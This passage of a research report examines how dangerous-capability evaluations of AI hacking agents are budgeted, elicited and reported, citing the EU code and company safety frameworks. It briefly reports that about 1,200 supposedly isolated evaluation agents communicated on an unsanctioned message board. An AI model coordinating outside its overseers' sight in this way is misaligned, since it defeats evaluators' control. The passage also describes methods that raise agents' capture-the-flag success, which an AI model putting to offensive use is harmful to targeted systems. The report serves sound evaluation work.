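AISI's protocol covers how to run experiments, while STREAM (*A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports*), proposed in August 2025, covers how to report them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and includes examples of good reporting and a three-page template. On elicitation, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to identify the model version they tested, the safeguards in force during the test and the methods they used to get the model's best performance.

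The focus on biology leaves out some details that matter more for agents. A test of written questions has no elaborate scaffold, and its token budget may hardly affect the score. In a cyber range, the budget and the routine that shortens old records can determine how far the agent gets. A standard for reporting hacking evaluations would need to cover both.

In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on how to choose automated benchmarks for language models, run the tests, and analyze and report the results. METR (2025) published an outline for a company safety framework that links to the code of practice for developers under the EU's AI law. The outline has headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, rigorous evaluations and the contents of model reports. Such an outline can prompt a company to address each subject, but the company still decides how specific to be.

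Scoring evaluation reports could push developers to make them less vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 review that gave one developer's rule on elicitation resources 75%, scored the promises in the company's policy. Scoring the reports would show whether developers keep such promises. Disclosure and quality would need separate marks, because a developer could disclose every setting of a very weak test.

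### How far published evaluations lag the frontier

Academic papers also often evaluate AI that lags behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor's 2026 audit, which found that most papers omit the evaluation date, measured this lag. Starace reports the result for 4,766 papers, fewer than the 18,574 that Gringras and Salahshoor examined, perhaps because some papers lacked the information needed to calculate it. The median paper was 10.85 points behind the best AI available at the time of the evaluation.

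The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI introduced the index in 2025 and set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. A lag of 10.85 points is therefore a little more than half the gap between those two models, which came out 14 months apart. Anyone who relies on a typical paper to judge what AI can do is likely to underestimate the leading systems considerably, and the delay between evaluation and publication makes this worse.

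Gringras and Salahshoor call this lag a "publication elicitation gap", but it is broader than the elicitation gap for a single model. A paper can fall behind the frontier because of its choice of model, even if the researchers elicited that model perfectly.

The total also doesn't separate the reasons for the lag. Some researchers can't afford the best model or don't have access to it. Others choose a small one deliberately, as Liu did to test 32 versions of a scaffold on Llama 3.1 8B, which would have been very expensive with a leading model. Such an experiment may be good despite a large lag, as long as nobody reads its scores as the limit of current AI. Testing a leading model with reasoning switched off is a different fault, which changing one setting could have corrected. Because the total combines these cases, it is a useful warning about the literature as a whole but can't be used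 to correct an individual paper's results.

When a paper gives no evaluation date, anyone measuring the lag has to estimate the date, which adds another uncertainty. If the tests took place six months earlier than assumed, the model was closer to the frontier than it appears.

A paper that changes both the scaffold and the evaluation format but discloses only the scaffold change can also overstate the scaffold's effect. Starace cites a separate study by Gringras, with 62,808 observations of six leading models in four deployment setups, in which scaffolds had only a small effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same.

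### How much to disclose

Zhang and colleagues complain that published tables leave out the harness. In dangerous capability evaluations, this omission can have serious consequences. A company may use a low score to justify a release, and if its report omits the number of attempts or the token budget, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed or the company hardly tried. The company also has an incentive not to try hard, because weak elicitation costs less and a low score lets it avoid expensive safeguards.

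A developer can reply that a full account would help attackers, which is a good argument for keeping some scaffolds secret. Written instructions greatly raised agents' scores on Li's office tasks, and a detailed prompt for a cyber range might similarly help an attacker who already has access to a capable model. Attackers could also directly use any published notes that specialists wrote about a type of target.

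Most of the nine details carry much less risk. An attacker can't do anything with the number of attempts, the hours engineers spent on tuning, or the name of the older model in an ablation. Token budgets are slightly more useful, since an attacker could use them to judge whether a longer run is worth paying for, but AISI has already published that information for several models and an attacker could learn it from a few runs. If the scaffold itself is dangerous, the evaluator can describe what it does and whether it contains advice about the targets, without printing the prompts.

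The other reply is that developers would reveal trade secrets. A complete account of how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, for example, would have helped competitors train better agents. But Wallace and colleagues could still report the number of training challenges, the tools and the small rise in hacking scores. Readers can learn a good deal from those facts about how much fine-tuning contributed, but very little about how to reproduce OpenAI's training.

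Developers can share some secrets with a smaller audience. Under the European code of practice, they give their full model reports to the EU's AI Office. When they publish a summary, they may remove material that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. An outside evaluator can also read the prompts and run its own tests under a confidentiality agreement. The public then has to trust whoever sees the material instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if that party is independent and free to disagree publicly.

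If a report has no ablation, readers can't tell whether the developer withheld the result or never ran the experiment. These two cases have very different implications for the score, and the developer could say which is true in one sentence without revealing sensitive details.

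## Budgets for scaffold strength

A scaffold budget is a stated limit on the compute, money, labour and outside knowledge an evaluator may put into elicitation. Even when a report discloses every setting of a test, readers can't settle whether the evaluator tried hard enough unless they agree on how much effort is enough. The bounded-help reading of "can" requires a budget, and so does any claim about a model's safety that another team could refute.

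### Units and what they miss

An evaluator can state a budget in at least six units:

| Unit | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Human work on the scaffold, and differences in price between models |
| Dollars | Spending on models and paid tools | Skill, and changes in price after the test |
| Computing hours | Time on a given processor, including training | Models that run only on their developer's servers |
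| Engineer-weeks | Human work on the scaffold | How good the engineers are, and how much AI helped them |
| Cooperating agents | How many agents work on a task together | How much each agent does |
| Outside knowledge | Documents, hints and expert advice | It has no natural scale |

(The compute-equivalent gain is not on this list because it measures what help is worth, not what it costs.)

Attackers can substitute some of these resources for others. Someone with a good engineer may need fewer tokens, and someone with plenty of money can partly make up for a poor scaffold with more attempts. A budget measured in a single unit therefore doesn't account for what attackers can do with the other resources.

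The gap between two models on the same runs can also look quite different depending on the unit. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared the costs of several models on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. DeepSeek v4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls per challenge, about seven times as many as GPT-5.5, which made 21. But each DeepSeek call cost about a sixth as much, so the cost per solved challenge was fairly similar, at $1.45 for DeepSeek and $1.16 for GPT-5.5.

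Evaluators usually set limits for each agent separately, so they can easily overlook how many agents are cooperating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. If each of 1,200 agents may use 50 million tokens, the group may use 60 billion, and once one agent shares a discovery, the others don't have to use tokens to make it again. A budget should state how many agents may run, whether they can share information, and the total limit for the group.

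Outside knowledge is the hardest item to limit because it has no sensible unit of measurement. An evaluator can instead list what the scaffold may contain. The list might allow public manuals and general advice about a type of flaw, and exclude anything written by someone who has seen the test tasks.

### What eight hours of computing can buy

Wei and colleagues gave their hypothetical attacker 8 H100 GPU hours, which cost less than $36 at 2025 cloud prices. They spent this budget on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a high school competition, or about a dollar per task.

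Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a 2024 model. With up to 20 rounds of interaction per attempt and at most 1,024 tokens per reply, it solved an average of 58% of the tasks in a single attempt. They then tried five ways to improve it, using another 54 tasks for practice:

- **Repeated sampling.** The agent starts again from scratch after a failure. The budget covers up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds each.
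- **Longer attempts.** The agent gets more rounds before the scaffold stops it. The single-attempt success rate stopped rising at 40 rounds. Agents often got stuck and repeated the same command, which extra rounds can't fix. With 50 rounds per attempt, the budget covers only five attempts.
- **Prompt refinement.** After a failure, the same model reads the record of the attempt along with its own earlier advice. It writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, and the scaffold adds this to the task description for the next attempt. The budget covers at most 15 rounds of refinement.
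- **Self-training.** The agent attempts the practice tasks, and the attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs. One pass through the practice tasks gave 33 successes, which were enough to improve results on the test tasks.
- **Workflow refinement.** The same model rewrites part of the scaffold's code several times, and the attacker keeps the version that does best on the practice tasks. Testing each new version takes about 2 GPU hours.

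The gain of more than 40% over the 58% baseline implies a success rate above 81%. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the baseline is for one attempt, while the higher figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Wei and colleagues also chose the best setting for each method using the same 36 tasks. But for an attacker who can reset the target, any success counts, so the higher figure is more relevant.

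Prompt refinement did best, even though the budget covered fewer than half as many refined attempts as plain ones. An agent that starts from scratch on each attempt can keep making the same mistake. Suppose only one of ten equally likely approaches to a task works. An agent that never repeats a failed approach will succeed within ten attempts, but one that picks at random each time has a 35% chance of failing all ten. The advice in a refined prompt is less reliable than this example assumes, since the model may misunderstand why it failed.

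The result also implies that an evaluator who measures only pass@k, where the attempts are independent, will underestimate an attacker who does something as simple as asking the model what went wrong. The model deserves most of the credit for the improvement because it writes the advice, and the scaffold only passes it on.

Self-training for ten passes over the successful runs, instead of five, raised the agent's single-attempt score on the practice tasks but made its attempts more alike, so extra attempts added less. An attacker with only one chance at a target might prefer ten passes, if the improvement carries over to new tasks, while an attacker who can retry would probably do better with five.

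The size of the budget also affects which method looks best. Wei and colleagues distinguish compute spent on preparing an agent from compute spent on the attack. Self-training took about 6 GPU hours of preparation, which left enough for only about three attempts at the test tasks. But the attacker only has to prepare the agent once. Spread over 10,000 targets, 6 GPU hours is about two seconds of GPU time per target. So a budget for a large criminal campaign should put more into preparation than a budget for an attack on one company.

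### Why exclude outside knowledge?

Wei and colleagues did not let the attacker use a stronger model, expert hints or any other outside information, because it would then be unclear whether the risk came from the model or from the other source. They connect this restriction with law and policy, since US courts may ask which modifications of a model a developer should have foreseen. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that other people fine-tuned with less than a specified amount of compute.

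Riegler's experiment, in which a small model found nine planted flaws, shows what can happen without this restriction. The model's success came almost entirely from the builder's knowledge, so the score provided very little information about the weights.

But real attackers have no reason to follow such a rule. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could add a web browser, or read the failed runs and correct the prompt by hand. Their result is good evidence of what the model contributes, but it probably underestimates the danger. An evaluator who needs to know both should run the evaluation under two budgets, one without outside knowledge and one with whatever the attacker could realistically obtain. The difference between the two scores shows how much safety depends on keeping that knowledge scarce.

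### From a threat model to a budget

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what resources they have. An evaluator can turn it into a budget by answering a few questions:

1. How much money does the attacker have, and how many targets must it cover?
2. How long can the attacker work before the attack loses its value?
3. What can the attacker build, and what can they download?
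4. Which version of the model can they use, and can they train it further?
5. Can they try again after a failure?

Suppose a lone attacker has $80, a free scaffold and a list of 100 targets about as hard as the Cybench challenges. The attacker could spend $0.80 on each target. A criminal group with $100,000 could spend $1,000 on each of the same targets.

Kassianik and colleagues provide a cost curve for this. They gave each model a simple ReAct loop with a command line, Python and automatic summaries of long records. Each model attempted 39 challenges three times, with up to three submissions per attempt. The limit was set in dollars rather than tokens, and the software stopped most runs at $2.10 of model use. To find the score at a lower limit, they went back through the finished runs and counted any attempt that had spent more than $0.80 as a failure. The agents weren't told about the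 limit, so runs actually stopped at $0.80 would probably have gone much the same way.

| Model | Success with $0.80 | Success with up to $2.10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points |

The first column applies to the lone attacker, who would break into about 56 of the 100 targets with Opus 4.8. The group can afford far more than $2.10 per target, so the second column gives only a lower bound for them. For GPT-5.5, the bound is probably close to the group's actual result, because the curve is nearly flat and has little room left to rise. For Opus 4.8, it may be much too low. An extra $1.30 per target added about 19 points (95% interval: 10 to 29), and the curve was still rising at $2.10.

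Suppose a company has decided to add safeguards once a model solves 70% of these challenges. Based on the same runs, Opus 4.8 is below that level if the company is considering the lone attacker and above it if the company is considering the group.

A flat curve can also be misleading. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 43.9% both with a $0.80 limit and in its full runs, but only because the evaluators had stopped the full runs at $0.75. Kassianik and colleagues point out that the matching scores do not show that the model is unable to use a larger budget.

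The cost curve doesn't include the time an attacker would need to work on the scaffold and check the results. It also applies only if the model complies with requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of its 117 runs and scored 9.4%. In later runs, after OpenAI had verified the evaluators' account, it scored 87.2%. Other conditions may have changed between the two sets of runs, so verification may not explain the whole difference. Even so, spending more money would hardly have helped before the account was verified. A budget should therefore specify the attacker's access to the model as well as their spending.

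Evaluators should also be careful about applying a cost curve from one kind of task to another. Kassianik and colleagues had the same models investigate recorded security incidents, a defensive task. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. The extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed an important clue.

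### What the EU code requires

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules on dangerous capabilities, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to developers of the most advanced models. These developers must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. The chapter's examples of what they might adapt are test-time compute, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

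Developers must meet two minimum standards. First, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario they are assessing, which bases the budget on a threat model. Second, they must match the way they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. The second standard matters when ordinary customers have better scaffolds than the likely attackers, because the developer must then test with scaffolds as good as the customers'.

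The code also covers the evaluation team's resources. The team must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to fix bugs or refusals that would artificially lower a score. Where appropriate, it should also have access to the model's activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives a figure only for time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, and leaves the amounts of money, tokens and labour to the developer.

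That makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has complied. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the rule. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These methods are sensible, but a reader can't judge whether five attempts match what a misuse actor could do without knowing which actor the developer had in mind.

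### What the companies' own policies require

OpenAI has the most demanding wording of the three largest Western developers. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, calls for tests that approximate the "full capability" that attackers in OpenAI's threat model could elicit. Evaluators should use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators may also need to fine-tune the model. The framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and OpenAI commits to reassessing its tests as scaffolds improve.

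These rules may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and California law.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses softer wording, saying the company will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. Because other actors may put much more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk, it concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative.

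The framework makes an exception for AI research. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone else to work significantly harder than it does on automating AI research, so it may also judge a model by how much it speeds up the company's own work. That is reasonable for a leading developer, whose staff have strong incentives to get the most out of the model. It wouldn't work for hacking, because a government could easily assign more people to the problem than a company has on its test team.

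The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, specified using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally what further research would add. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise buffer.

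Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, doesn't specify how strong elicitation must be, only that Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. But the policy describes some attackers in enough detail to suggest a budget. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. An evaluation in which one contractor spent a weekend on elicitation would fall short of that, although the policy doesn't make this comparison.

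METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies include commitments on elicitation, among them Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It is sensible to match an evaluator's resources to the attacker's, and the EU code, OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2024 policy all adopted some form of this principle. But none of the rules above specifies how many dollars or engineer-weeks a particular attacker has, so two companies could follow the same wording and run tests whose costs differ a hundredfold.

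### Minimum informative budgets

A budget based on an attacker's resources may be too small to reveal much about the model. AISI is therefore working to define minimum informative budgets, which are large enough that a low score reflects the model's ability and not a run that ended too early. A budget is large enough if the model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing as the token budget rises.

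The length of a task gives a rough idea of where that point will be. In hacking and software tests, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs follow a power law:

tokens needed = a · tᵇ

where t is the time a skilled person takes, a is a constant, and b is roughly between 0.7 and 1.0. Suppose a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens. A 20-hour task would then take between about 16 million (2 million × 20^0.7) and 40 million (2 million × 20). This fits AISI's results on "The Last Ones", a range of about that length, which no model completed with a budget below 30 million tokens. The 2 million is an invented starting point, so this is only a rough check, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

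Failing a range like this with a limit of 10 million tokens would therefore be very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, though it would still be informative about an attacker limited to 10 million tokens. Evidence about such an attacker may be enough for a company that can limit each customer's use, provided that the attacker can't open more accounts. A company that plans to publish weights needs evidence that the model itself lacks the ability.

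Finding the point where reach stops growing can take a very large token budget. AISI mentions an Epoch AI test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens on one task and made progress that earlier models could not. AISI is developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller ones. Since a fault in the scaffold can also flatten the curve, an evaluator should try at least one other scaffold before treating a flat curve as the model's limit. The minimum budget may fall as newer models solve the same tasks with fewer tokens.

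### Safety margins and repeat tests

Even a generous budget covers only the scaffolds available on the day of the test. Evaluators can allow for later improvements by leaving a safety margin between the measured score at which they act and the dangerous level. METR's outline for a company safety framework calls for appropriate margins and for specific points during development and deployment that trigger new evaluations.

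The size of the margin and the timing of the next test depend on each other. A company can wait until the next test if

s + g + r · T < D

where s is the measured score, g is the evaluator's estimate of what better elicitation would already add today, r is the expected monthly gain from new scaffolds and cheaper computing, T is the number of months until the next test, and D is the dangerous level. Suppose s is 40%, g is 10 points, r is 3 points a month and D is 65%. With six months until the next test, the total is 68%, so the company should add safeguards now. With three months it is 59%, and the company can wait. Frequent testing therefore allows a smaller margin.

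But testing more often can make the tests worse. Anthropic originally repeated its full assessment after every three months of accumulated post-training enhancements. It lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 because it found that the shorter one led its teams to run evaluations often instead of improving them. A hurried test would increase g, which would cancel some of the benefit of a smaller T.

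Events other than fixed dates can also trigger an evaluation. The European Commission's code asks developers to run lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life, which they can define by time, training compute, user access or the computing power available to the model in use. The release of a much better public scaffold would also be a sensible trigger, since it can suddenly raise a model's score without any change to the weights.

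Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn it when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may test more often or change the thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may also update the threshold. This is reasonable when the original test was a poor guide to danger, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure move the threshold after a model has crossed it. Outsiders should therefore be able to see the old and new thresholds and the reason for the change.

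The weakest parts of the inequality are g and r. Nobody can measure g directly, because it concerns setups the evaluator hasn't tried, and r can jump when someone has a good idea. Anthropic's reason for dropping its sixfold buffer applies to any precise margin. An evaluator can still publish the estimates so that others can check them when better scaffolds appear.

### Can a budget stay valid?

An attack that costs $1,000 today may cost far less in two years, and AISI expects larger token budgets to become more accessible as prices drop. If the cost of achieving a given result halves every year, an evaluator who wants a conclusion to hold for two years should test with four times the attacker's current budget. Stating the budget in tokens doesn't avoid the problem, because the attacker will be able to buy more tokens for the same money.

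Specialists may need two months to write a scaffold, but once they publish it, anyone else can get it in minutes. A budget in engineer-weeks should therefore count the time an attacker needs to obtain a scaffold, which is almost none for public software. OpenAI's rule about the best available scaffolds handles public ones well. Private ones are more difficult because someone might leak or reinvent them, perhaps with the help of a strong model. If a conclusion has to hold for a year or more, it seems safer to assume that attackers will get any scaffold a small expert team could write in a few weeks.

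**Developers can't recall published weights.** Repeat tests are therefore of little use, and T in the inequality above becomes the whole period during which people will want to use the weights. At a gain of 3 points a month, even a model that scored zero would pass the dangerous level in under two years. Gains probably won't continue at that rate, but any margin designed for a six-month interval is still inadequate.

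The developer should budget for the best-resourced people likely to download the model, and include fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did something like this for gpt-oss-120b when they assumed an attacker with at least $1 million worth of computing. Improvements to an old model won't matter much if stronger ones are freely available within a year, but that depends on other developers publishing them.

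**A company can choose a budget under which its model will pass.** In the example with a 70% threshold, a company could set the limit at $0.80 if it wanted to release Opus 4.8 without new safeguards, or at $2.10 if it wanted to seem cautious, and it wouldn't have to misreport anything in either case.

The company can partly remedy this problem by committing to a budget before it sees any results, and by publishing the whole cost curve so that readers can choose their own limit. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. This removes much of the freedom to choose, at least for those two settings. If the evaluator cannot afford this, the score should count only as a lower bound.

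Outside evaluators can also help, and the European Commission's code generally requires them unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. But independent evaluators can still run a weak test if the company decides which attacker they imitate. A company that assumes a lone amateur can justify almost any small budget, so evaluators need to be able to challenge the threat model as well as the number of tokens.
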